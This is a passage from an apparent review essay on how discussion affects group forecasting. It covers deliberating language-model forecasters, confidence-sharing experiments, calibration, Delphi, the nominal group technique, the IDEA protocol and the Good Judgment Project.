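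Bauer and Haret suspect that the first case is the most realistic, since few people look at 40% of the evidence before forming an opinion. But the result depends heavily on the majority keeping quiet. Real people usually answer back when challenged, and they can also reject evidence they don't trust, which the model doesn't allow. In practice, a chair who asks only the dissenters for their reasons will hear only one side of the evidence. The majority should have to give its reasons too, even if everyone thinks they are obvious.

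### Two forecasting tests with language models

Researchers choose the facts in hidden-profile experiments so that the private ones matter, but private facts might not matter in real forecasting. Two studies have used language models to test whether discussion helps more when forecasters have different information, and they reached different conclusions.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and then revised its own. For each question, the researchers extracted three pieces of background information from comments on the tournament's website and gave each model either a different piece or all three.

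They measured accuracy by log loss. Like the Brier score, it is lower for better forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Discussion reduced log loss by 0.022 when the models had different information and by 0.020 when they had the same information, so having separate facts to pool brought no clear extra benefit. Only the second reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.017, compared with 0.18 for the first), because the effect varied less from question to question.

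However, the information wasn't much use. Before any discussion, models that had all three pieces didn't forecast significantly better than models that had none, so the experiment is little guide to whether pooling more useful information would improve forecasts. It does show that discussion can improve forecasts for other reasons, since different models gained from reading each other's reasoning even when they all had the same information. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing.

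Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave their models much more to read, collecting up to 30 documents on each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their system, InfoDelphi, gives the most relevant half of the documents to all three copies of a model and divides the rest among them. Each copy makes a forecast, reads the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecasts again. The system then combines the three forecasts, giving more weight to the more extreme ones.

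| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Different documents, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Different documents, discussion | 0.178 |
| Different documents, models exchange numbers without reasons | 0.211 |
| Same documents for everyone, discussion | 0.193 |
| Different documents, a third round | 0.196 |

Li, Tao and colleagues found that discussion improved the score by 0.028 when the models had different documents. Removing those differences by giving every model all the documents eliminated 0.015 of that gain. They describe this as most of the gain, but their scores suggest it is about half.

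Even the 0.015 difference is uncertain. Three runs of the full system with the main model averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the run that scored 0.178 was better than average. The average is barely better than the 0.193 for models that had all read the same documents. The weighting of extreme forecasts mattered at least as much as the division of documents, because weighting the three forecasts equally worsened the score to 0.196.

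The result for exchanging numbers without reasons is easier to believe, because it is the largest difference in the table and has a simple explanation. Like the three experts, forecasters who see only each other's numbers can't tell whether they have the same evidence.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Schneider and Schramm tested facts that didn't improve the forecasts, while InfoDelphi's advantage from separate documents is small enough that it may be partly luck. Neither study gives much reason to withhold useful evidence from any panel member. But people, unlike models, can't read 30 documents in a few seconds, so a panel has to divide the reading. An organiser could give everyone a short common briefing, assign each further document to two members, and collect their written notes before anyone gives a forecast. This could be done whether or not economists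 and AI specialists already know different things about AI.

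## Confident speakers: experiments on confidence as a signal of accuracy

When one panel member reports something nobody else has read, the others have to decide how much to believe it, and often their only clue is how confident that member sounds. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how much pairs of people gain from this clue in a simple visual task.

Two displays appeared one after the other, each for less than a tenth of a second. Both showed six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained this patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and in most of the experiments they then learned whether it was right.

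The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is higher for people who can reliably detect fainter differences. They then compared each pair's sensitivity with that of its better member.

### What a pair gains from accurate confidence

A pair's gain depends on what its members manage to tell each other. Bahrami and colleagues compared four possibilities. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, and the last two columns show the result when the better member's sensitivity is 1.

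| What the pair uses | Pair's sensitivity | Partner at 0.6 | Partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| The better member's choice, once feedback shows who that is | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each member's choice and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| What each member saw and, separately, how reliable that member is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.17 | 1.04 |

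The formula for sharing confidence can be derived by measuring each person's reading in units of their own random error. A contrast difference of d then produces an average reading of s₁d in one person and s₂d in the other, where a positive reading favors one display and a negative reading favors the other. People are more confident the further their reading is from zero, so going with the more confident person gives the same answer as adding the two readings and taking the sign of the total. The total averages (s₁ + s₂)d, but its random error is √2 rather than 2, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the average by this error gives (s₁ + s₂)d/√2, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

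The pair does better than its better member only if the partner is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive. On a display where the better member alone would be right 84% of the time, a partner 60% as sensitive would be right 73% of the time alone, and the pair would be right 87% of the time. A partner 30% as sensitive would be right 62% of the time alone, and the pair would be right 82% of the time.

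Two people can lose by sharing accurate confidence because confidence mixes how strong the evidence looked with how reliable the person is. Suppose Anna's typical error is 1 and she sees a difference of 1 in favour of the second display. Ben has a sensitivity of 0.3, so his typical error is 3.3, and he sees a difference of 5 in favour of the first. If differences of every size were equally likely beforehand, Anna should be 84% sure and Ben 93% sure, so the pair goes with Ben. But somebody who knew both readings and both typical errors would be about 70% sure that Anna was right. Because Anna's reading is more precise, the difference is probably small and most of what Ben saw was probably noise.

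The results fitted the confidence formula well. In 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar sensitivities, the pair clearly outperformed its better member. With 11 other pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise at random to one person's display, both displays or neither. When only one display was noisy, the pairs no longer reliably beat their better members, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better members.

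Talking was necessary for the gain. Another 14 pairs saw only each other's choices, and a computer picked one of them to settle each disagreement. They did no better than their better members, even though they received feedback every time. Feedback was not necessary, since 11 pairs who never learned the right answers still gained from talking.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

Because the noise came and went at random, people in that experiment had no chance to learn whose view was worse. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, made this much easier to learn by giving the noise to the same person throughout and telling both people after every trial who had been right. The 15 pairs that talked still did significantly worse than their better members would have done alone.

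Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that people in Denmark, Iran and China all gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, whatever the difference in ability. They did so even when the researchers told them about the difference or paid them for the pair's accuracy. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the better member of each pair was right about 70% of the time but followed their partner more than 40% of the time. The worse member followed the better one only about half the time.

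In the confidence formula, this equality bias lowers the pair's sensitivity, because adding two people's confidence at face value gives them equal weight. If Anna and Ben multiplied Ben's confidence by 0.3, his sensitivity relative to Anna's, before adding it to hers, the pair's sensitivity would rise from 0.92 to 1.04. That is the same sensitivity they would reach by telling each other what they saw and how reliable they are. Even a weak partner can therefore improve the pair's judgments, provided the pair knows how weak that partner is and weights their confidence accordingly.

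*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may hesitate to act on it because they want to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. The 2012 experiment offers some support for a social explanation. Another 15 pairs with the same unequal displays could not talk and saw only a mark showing each person's choice and confidence on a five-step scale. These pairs did about as well as their better members and significantly better than the pairs that talked.

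Conversation sometimes works better than ratings, though. When both people had equally clear displays, pairs that only talked did best, and pairs that also used the confidence marks did significantly worse. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that the effort of rating one's own confidence interferes with the conversation. These were small experiments with men who already knew their partners, so they are weak evidence for how to design expert panels.

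### When sounding sure passes for knowing

Pairs in the visual task could learn about each other over many trials. In a typical meeting, people know much less about who is reliable, and they tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think that adviser more knowledgeable, despite the adviser's overconfidence.

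The heuristic works well when people who know more are also surer, as they often are. But people also rely on confidence when it misleads them. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Asher Koriat in which this made pairs less accurate than individuals. A question with a tempting wrong answer could have this effect. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel surer than someone hesitating between Canberra and Melbourne.

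Listeners lose trust in confident speakers after learning of a mistake. Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in imaginary trials. Confident witnesses were initially more credible, but witnesses lost more credibility for an error if they had been confident about it. A less confident witness could then seem more credible than a confident one. Listeners therefore seem to care whether a speaker's confidence is justified, but they can correct their first impression only if they learn of the mistake.

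People also adjust to each other's way of expressing confidence. The same paper on trait confidence describes work by Fusaroli and colleagues in which pairs came to express confidence in more similar language over time, and the pairs whose language matched most gained most in accuracy. This makes sense if "fairly sure" initially means different things to different people. But *Making better decisions in groups* points out that matching also hides differences in ability. If Ben is less accurate than Anna but learns to sound as sure as she does, the pair loses the only sign that his view is worse.

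### When the surest members know most

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, tested whether the link between confidence and knowledge explains why discussion helps some groups and harms others. In two laboratory studies, 211 teams held 969 face-to-face discussions about quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. As Silver and Mellers explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, people typed in an estimate, rated their confidence in it, then turned their chairs around and talked for two or three minutes. Afterwards they entered a new estimate, without having to agree. The researchers compared the average estimates before and after discussion.

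They also scored each group on how well its members' confidence tracked their accuracy before the discussion, and called this score collective calibration. A group scores well if its more accurate members are more confident than its less accurate ones. The overall level of confidence doesn't matter, so a group in which everyone is far too confident can still score well.

The example from earlier sections shows why the score should matter. Four people estimated 60, 80, 110 and 190 when the truth was 100. Suppose they rate their confidence from 1 to 4, and each person's influence on the group is proportional to that rating.

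| Estimate | Confidence if the group is well calibrated | Confidence if the group is poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 3 |
| 190 | 1 | 4 |
| **Group's average after discussion** | **99** | **121** |

The four estimates averaged 110 before discussion. They are the same in both cases, but listening to the most confident person nearly eliminates the error in one and more than doubles it in the other.

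In the experiments, groups with better collective calibration were more likely to improve through discussion, even after accounting for how much they knew beforehand. Groups were also more likely to improve if their members could identify who knew most.

Silver and colleagues argue that well-calibrated groups improve because people listen to their most confident members. This is plausible, but the researchers measured calibration rather than assigning people to groups by it. People who know the limits of their knowledge may also ask better questions or listen more carefully, and either habit could produce the same result. Calibration also can't be measured on an open question, because calculating it requires the right answer. An organiser deciding whether to hold a discussion would have to measure calibration on other questions and hope that people are similarly calibrated on the open one.

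The participants were poor judges of whether discussion had worked. They expected it to help and afterwards said that it had. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that groups became more confident about 90% of the time but more accurate only about 55% or 60%. He and Mellers tentatively call this an illusion of effective discussion. As in Zurich, though, some of the extra confidence was probably justified, because members' own estimates usually improve more often than the group's average does.

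### Discussion as practice in knowing what one knows

If people's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, an organiser can use it without any discussion, by giving more weight to the estimates of people who say they know more. The formula is

weighted average = sum of (competence × estimate) ÷ sum of competence

where competence is each person's rating of their own knowledge of the question. Goedde-Menke, Diecidue and colleagues, in *Getting more wisdom out of the crowd*, illustrate it with the share of German electricity demand met by fossil fuels in 2021, which was 60%. Suppose six people estimate 20%, 32%, 35%, 48%, 50% and 65%. The simple average is 42%. If they rate their competence 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 7, in that order, the weighted average is 49%. But if the ratings are 6, 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3, it is 36%, and the organiser would have done better to ignore them.

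The researchers tested the formula with 288 students in groups of 12, who estimated percentages and rated their own competence. Between some of the questions, the students discussed their answers. These discussions covered different questions from the ones that followed, so they couldn't have revealed the later answers.

Among students who had not yet had any discussions, weighting by competence gave a mean squared error 1% higher than simple averaging did. After two rounds of discussion, the weighted average's error was 6% lower than the simple average's, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. After four rounds it was 26% lower, which made the weighted average about as accurate as a prediction market run by the same students. Goedde-Menke and colleagues suggest that discussion gives people hints about whether their confidence is justified and makes them defend their reasoning.

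The result after four rounds rests on only eight groups answering two questions each. Higher self-rated competence clearly went with greater accuracy in two of those 16 cases and with lower accuracy in none. Before discussion, it had clearly gone with greater accuracy in two of 64 cases and with lower accuracy in nine. The improvement is encouraging, but most cases showed no clear relationship either before or after discussion.

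### Economists and AI specialists in one room

None of these experiments involved experts from different fields discussing AI, so we can only infer what they imply for such a panel. There are three reasons to expect confidence to be a worse guide to accuracy on such a panel than in the laboratory.

Experts can't easily check claims outside their own field. If an AI specialist says that a new training method will soon make systems much more reliable, an economist on the panel may have no way to tell whether the claim is well supported or just hopeful. The AI specialist has the same problem when the economist says that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Each may then judge the other's claim by how sure the other sounds. Panel members may also give a speaker's views on one subject more weight because the speaker was confident about another, so that somebody who is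 rightly confident about what AI systems can do gets too much influence over the panel's forecast of unemployment.

Fields may also differ in how people express doubt. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that different people can use the same words or numbers for very different levels of uncertainty. If one profession expects its members to state a clear view and another expects them to list every reservation, members of the first will sound more knowledgeable even when the evidence is equally good.

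In theory, the best way to combine separate votes is to weight each by the voter's confidence, according to Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. But differences in how people use confidence numbers can reverse a panel's answer. Suppose an AI specialist is 90% sure that a product will be on sale within two years, and two economists are each 60% sure that it won't. If they started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the specialist's odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the economists' combined odds of 2.25 to 1, and the panel should put the chance that the product will be on sale by then at 80%. But if only 65% of the things this specialist calls 90% likely come true, the specialist's odds should be less than 2 to 1, and the panel's estimate should fall to 45%.

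Feedback could correct such mistakes, but it is scarce on questions about AI in 2040 or 2050. The pairs in the visual task gained from talking even without feedback, and Bahrami and colleagues suggest that shared confidence can replace feedback when nobody can know the outcome. That is reasonable for eyesight, because people have used their eyes all their lives and know how it feels to be unsure of what they saw. Nobody has made hundreds of twenty-year forecasts about AI and seen how they turned out, so an expert's feeling of certainty may be a poor guide to accuracy. Listeners also can't punish a confident error until it becomes apparent, and by then the panel's forecast may have shaped policy for many years.

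### Private forecasts, calibration scores and track records

An organiser can easily ask for private probabilities before discussion. The experiments here on pairs and teams all began with private answers, and confident people could still pull their groups in the wrong direction. But the organiser can use the private answers to see how far the panel moved and towards whom. If everyone has moved towards one speaker, the organiser can ask each member which of that speaker's reasons persuaded them. In the interview, Mellers similarly advised people not to change an estimate unless they trust the reasons for doing so. She also proposed asking everyone, including the shy members, to explain their estimate and to think of at least one reason why they might be wrong. She and Silver had not yet tested whether these tips improve group discussions.

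An organiser could also measure each panellist's calibration directly, by asking for probabilities on questions that will resolve within months. Mellers and her co-workers found that teaching people about probability improved the calibration of their forecasts of world events. Silver suggests that employers test job candidates on both their answers and how sure they are of each one. But none of these studies formed separate teams of well-calibrated and poorly calibrated people to test whether the well-calibrated teams benefited more from discussion.

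Weighting forecasters by past accuracy avoids relying on how they rate themselves. The organiser should apply the weights by formula rather than show the panel everyone's record and let it decide how much weight to give each person. In the equality-bias experiments, the pairs knew who was better and still gave each other nearly equal weight.

Differences between short track records are mostly luck, though. Suppose two forecasters each have a 70% chance of getting any question right. After ten questions, one of them will be ahead by three or more correct answers about 22% of the time. Giving the leader much more weight would then reward luck, so the weights should stay close to equal when records are this short.

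Even a long record of accuracy may not carry over to a different kind of question. In the network experiments, accuracy on one type of estimate hardly predicted accuracy on another, and in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views of long-run danger. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks a year ahead may justify giving a forecaster extra weight on the following year's benchmarks, but there is little evidence yet that it justifies extra weight on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

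## Discussion under rules: Delphi, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol

Since the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation developed Delphi as an alternative to the ordinary meeting, researchers have been designing procedures to help panels exchange evidence without copying their most confident member. These procedures differ mainly in what people write down before they hear from anyone else, how much they learn about the others' answers, and whether they have to agree at the end.

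### Who sees what, and when

In an ordinary face-to-face meeting, people talk in any order and settle on one figure. Everyone hears each argument and knows who made it, and nobody has to commit to a number before the discussion starts.

In the nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq introduced in 1971, members work silently before and after a discussion. In the full version, they write down ideas alone, take turns reading them out until they have a shared list, discuss the list, and then vote or rank privately. For numerical questions, researchers usually shorten this so that each person writes an estimate, the group talks, and each person privately writes a new estimate. The group's answer is the mean or median of the new estimates. The short version is also called estimate-talk-estimate, and Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups,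 Delphi and prediction markets*, use the two names interchangeably. Despite the technique's name, the members are an interacting group, because they talk before giving their final answers.

Delphi replaces conversation with questionnaires. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version. Panellists first say which issues matter, and a facilitator turns their replies into a list of questions. The panellists answer these privately with numbers. The facilitator then tells everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panellists can revise their answers, and the facilitator may ask anyone in the lowest or highest quarter to explain why they disagree with the majority. Nobody on the panel learns who said what. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the average of the last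 round is the forecast. Most experiments leave out the opening round, and many also leave out the explanations, so people just see an average and answer again.

The IDEA protocol combines features of Delphi and the nominal group technique. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and give a private first estimate, then compare estimates and discuss their reasoning. Each expert then makes a second estimate, again privately and anonymously, and the organiser uses a formula to combine the second estimates.

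Each procedure prevents some of the failures described in earlier sections, at a price.

| Procedure | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face consensus | Ignoring other people's reasons, because members have to settle their differences | Hides any remaining disagreement and lets a confident or senior member take over |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | Copying the first number spoken, and giving in publicly at the end | Everyone has to meet, and talkative members can still dominate the conversation |
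| Delphi with numbers only | Deferring to status, because nobody knows whose number is whose | Cannot reveal facts that only one member knows, and hides who the experts are |
| Delphi with reasons | Deferring to status, while letting members share facts | More writing and reading, with no chance to ask a quick question |
| IDEA | Early copying and public pressure, while letting members question each other | Needs research time, a facilitator and two rounds of estimates, and people may recognise each other in discussion |

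### Five experts answer one question with IDEA

In this invented example, an organiser asks five experts for the probability that, by the end of 2029, AI systems will handle more than half of the customer calls at one of a country's five largest banks.

The experts spend a week investigating alone. Each writes down the lowest probability they find plausible, then the highest, then their best estimate, along with their reasons. The AI engineer, for example, writes 60%, 90% and 80%. They give the range first because, as Rowe and Wright explain, people who start with a central figure tend to set a range too close to it.

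| Expert | First estimate | What only this expert knows | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | 80% | New systems make far fewer mistakes on long calls | 50% |
| Labour economist | 20% | Earlier kinds of telephone automation spread slowly | 35% |
| Bank manager | 45% | In one bank's trial, AI already handles 35% of calls | 55% |
| Lawyer | 25% | A draft law would let any caller demand a person | 40% |
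| Generalist forecaster | 30% | Companies often miss their automation targets | 45% |
| **Mean** | **40%** | | **45%** |

The facilitator circulates the five estimates and the reasons for them, labelled A to E, and the experts then talk by video. Someone asks how A got to 80%. It turns out the engineer was counting every call an AI system answers, including those it passes to a person, while the others were counting only calls it finishes. The facilitator rewrites the question to say "finishes", and the engineer becomes less confident.

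The bank manager then describes the trial, which nobody else had heard of. The lawyer asks how many callers in the trial demanded to speak to a person, and the manager says about one in ten. That is fewer than the lawyer had feared, so the draft law now looks like a smaller obstacle.

Finally, the experts privately write down new estimates, without having to agree, and the organiser averages them. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 60 points to 20. The mean has risen by only five points, while the median has risen by 15, from 30% to 45%. The organiser should therefore decide which average to use before seeing the answers, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that looks right.

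If the five had exchanged only numbers, the engineer would probably have gone lower and some of the others higher, and nobody would have discovered that they were answering different questions. But a better discussion doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because the new mean improves on the old one only if the evidence supports a probability above 42.5%.

The organiser could also give some experts more weight than others. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether weights based on past performance are better than equal ones. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights, because organisers rarely have comparable records for everyone on a panel.

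### Writing a number down before talking

Writing down a first estimate takes a few minutes, and skipping it can make a group's estimate less accurate. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Minson, Mueller and Larrick compared pairs' joint estimates with the average of two independent ones. When the pairs didn't first make separate estimates, discussion greatly reduced their accuracy on every type of task, because they considered a narrower range of answers. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, pairs who estimated together from the start had an average error of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the averaged estimates of two people who answered separately.

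Two people who separately estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 might say 60 and 150, which average 105. But if they talk before making their own estimates and the first says 60, the second may start from that number, decide it sounds a little low and suggest 80. They might then settle on 70 without either of them considering 150.

When the pairs did write separate estimates first, the value of discussion depended on the task. Discussion beat averaging on quantities that could take a wide range of values, because people caught each other's enormous mistakes. For example, someone might predict that the world will spend $300 trillion on AI in 2035, which is more than twice the size of today's world economy. Averaging that with a partner's $2 trillion gives $151 trillion, but a minute's conversation would probably remove the mistake.

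For quantities with natural limits, such as percentages, discussion after separate estimates did about as well as averaging. Most probability forecasts fall into this group because they can't exceed 100%. The chance of a rare catastrophe may be an exception, because one expert might say 0.01% and another 10%, which is a thousand times as much. It would at least be worth checking whether a gap that large came from a numerical error.

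Requiring people to agree can also help. In the four studies of pairs in *Two to tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross found that people gave too little weight to their partner's estimate, especially when it was far from their own, and that having to reach a joint estimate through discussion improved accuracy. Someone who can keep their original estimate has less reason to take their partner's seriously. An organiser could get the benefits of both private and joint estimates by asking for private estimates, then a joint one, then private ones again, as the Buenos Aires researchers did.

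### Delphi's record against a plain average

RAND tested Delphi in 1968 on 14 groups of students in Los Angeles, using general-knowledge questions, and found that face-to-face discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not. Many other researchers have since run their own comparisons. Rowe and Wright count 16 studies that compared Delphi with an average of separate or first-round answers. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and about the same in two. (Collins gives the score as 12 out of 14, which leaves out the ties.)

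This tally is weaker evidence than it looks. Only five of the 12 favourable studies reported a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those five may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not or by an amount that chance could explain, and in the remaining two it helped only under certain conditions. The tally also does not measure the size of the gains. Fourteen of the 16 studies date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most used students.

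In one of the two unfavourable studies, Gustafson and colleagues (1973) asked people for the probability that somebody of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. The Delphi groups' final answers were less accurate than the average of their first answers on seven of the eight questions, and less accurate than those of separate nominal groups on six. Estimate-talk-estimate did better than both Delphi and ordinary discussion. But the Delphi groups sat face to face without talking, which is very different from exchanging anonymous written reasons.

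Rowe and Wright's review covers six direct comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique. Two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Delbecq, who helped invent the nominal group technique, co-authored both studies that favoured it. His involvement is a reason to want an independent replication.

Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with two ties and one mixed result. Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left three in favor of Delphi and one against. The mixed result came from a 1975 study by Brockhoff, in which Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. The forecasts may just have been harder. Still, much of the evidence comes from questions about facts, which is a reason for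 caution about using Delphi for forecasting.

### Numbers, reasons or just a second try

Part of Delphi's gain may come from letting people answer twice. In some experiments, control groups answered again without learning anything about the others' estimates. Rowe and Wright say the results suggest that Delphi's feedback was either unnecessary or harmful. But the feedback was usually just a mean or a median, so these experiments mostly tested a version of Delphi in which participants didn't see each other's reasons.

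In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three versions of Delphi. One group answered repeatedly with no feedback, another saw the panel's averages, and a third read the other panellists' reasons but saw no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that read reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. People who saw only averages made larger changes, which didn't tend to improve their accuracy. These results fit the earlier example of the failing company, and the InfoDelphi test, in which language models gained from exchanging reasons but not from exchanging numbers alone.

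Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from every panellist, not only from those with extreme estimates. Two people who both say 40% may have completely different reasons, and under the classical rules neither would have to explain them.

Panellists' prior knowledge also matters. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, staff from a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. People who know nothing about a question have little reason to keep their first guess, so they drift towards an average of other uninformed guesses.

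### Testing the procedures side by side

Comparing results across studies is risky because each used its own questions and its own version of Delphi. Two experiments tested several procedures on the same tasks.

In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), the Sniezek study mentioned in the first section, groups of five students saw 14 months of figures from a campus shop and predicted the next month's sales. Members first wrote individual forecasts, then each group used one of four procedures. The table shows how much each procedure reduced the percentage error compared with the plain average of the members' first forecasts.

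| Procedure | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| The group discusses who is best, and that person decides ("dictator") | 7.5% |
| Delphi, continued until the group agrees | 2.3% |
| The group lists reasons why sales might be above or below its average, then agrees | 1.3% |
| Open discussion until the group agrees | 0.8% |

The chosen members drifted towards the group's average, as described earlier, which gave their final forecasts 8.5% more error than their first ones. An organiser could avoid this by letting the group choose its best member but using the forecast that person wrote before the discussion. But Collins reports that there were only four groups, so the differences between the other three procedures are far too small to mean anything.

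Graefe and Armstrong ran a larger experiment, dividing 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each procedure. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900. The Delphi groups had two rounds and could write comments. Some groups instead traded in a prediction market, a method related to the forecasting tournaments in the next section.

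| Procedure | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on the mean of members' first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face consensus | 7.21 | Not measured |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |

The differences among the four procedures were not statistically significant. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the mean of its members' first answers, by about half a point. The Delphi groups' results were 3.6 points more accurate than the average student's first answer, so roughly 85% of that improvement came from averaging the first answers and the other 15% from everything that happened afterwards.

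Even the half-point gain is doubtful. Graefe and Armstrong used the mean for the first answers but the median for the final ones, so part of the gain may come from that change. In the example of the five experts, using the median instead of the mean would have changed the first forecast from 40% to 30% before anyone spoke.

Before the experiment, eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, predicted how the four procedures would rank. None expected ordinary meetings to beat any other procedure. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that the meetings did fairly well because the students had no bosses in the room and mostly knew the same things. They expect structured procedures to have a larger advantage when members know different things, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

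The students preferred talking to typing, and those who used estimate-talk-estimate gave the most favourable ratings on seven of eight questions about the experience. Delphi participants noticed the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's results, while people in ordinary meetings were the least confident. These reactions matter because people may refuse to act on a forecast from a procedure they dislike.

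The main test of IDEA used questions much closer to AI forecasting. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, asked people to predict geopolitical events, so nobody could look up or remember the answers. The protocol performed well compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. This is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show which steps of the protocol were responsible.

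### Choosing rules for a panel on AI

None of these experiments tested forecasts of AI's long-run effects. *Delphi* (1991), a review of the method, also suggests that typical laboratory versions differ in important ways from those used in practice. An organiser therefore has to choose among these methods mostly by judging which failure is most likely.

Anonymous estimates are useful when the panel includes a famous researcher or several members from the same company. But if an anonymous note claims that the latest AI system did badly in an unpublished test, the other panellists can't tell whether the writer ran the test or heard about it secondhand. The facilitator could check and add a line such as "this person took part in the test", which gives the panel the relevant credential without the name. Asking panellists to rate their own expertise is a weaker substitute, since Rowe and Wright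 report that such ratings have often been unrelated to actual expertise.

In a conversation, panellists can ask each other follow-up questions, but two people may do most of the asking and answering. Becker and colleagues suggest ensuring that everyone contributes equally, or dividing people into small groups with overlapping membership, so that information can spread without any one person becoming central.

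Requiring experts to agree is hard to justify when the purpose is to inform policy. If two specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and two others put it at 55%, they might settle on 30%. A minister who saw only the 30% would not know that none of the four had started near it. Private final estimates preserve the disagreement, as long as the organiser reports it. Delphi can also hide disagreement if the facilitator keeps adding rounds until people give way. Rowe and Wright warn against this when panellists have good reasons for their differences, and suggest that three rounds of numerical questions are usually enough.

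Extra rounds also give people more chances to drop out. Suppose five panellists say 10% and five say 50%, for a mean of 30%. If two of those who said 10% leave, the mean rises to 35% although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser should compare the final answers with the first answers of the people who stayed, and report both.

The wording of the question may matter as much as the procedure. In a 1984 study by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi made people more accurate about when events would happen but not about whether they would. One study can't establish that this holds for AI, but if it does, a panel might learn more from several rounds on when a milestone will be reached than from several on whether a catastrophe will ever happen.

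Rowe and Wright also recommend asking for frequencies where possible, because people reason better about them than about the probability of a single event. "Of 100 companies that announced a plan like this, how many carried it out?" is easier to answer sensibly than "How likely is this company to carry out its plan?" Many questions about advanced AI have no such set of past cases, but an organiser can still check that each panellist's answers are consistent. For example, a panellist might give a 40% chance that a milestone will arrive before 2035, 40% that it will arrive between 2035 and 2050, and 40% that it will arrive later or never. These add up to 120%, so the facilitator should show the panellist the total and let them decide which number to change.

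## Forecasting teams scored on real events: the Good Judgment Project

Most tests of Delphi and similar procedures used students, and many used questions whose answers were already known. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a longer and more realistic test, a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to different ways of forecasting, so its entry also served as an experiment on discussion.

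### Alone, with numbers, or in teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years, in which 199 questions were resolved. In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities and another 653 traded in a prediction market. Of those who gave probabilities, some worked alone. Others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. The rest joined teams of up to 25, whose members exchanged news articles, reasons and criticism on a website before each entered their own forecast.

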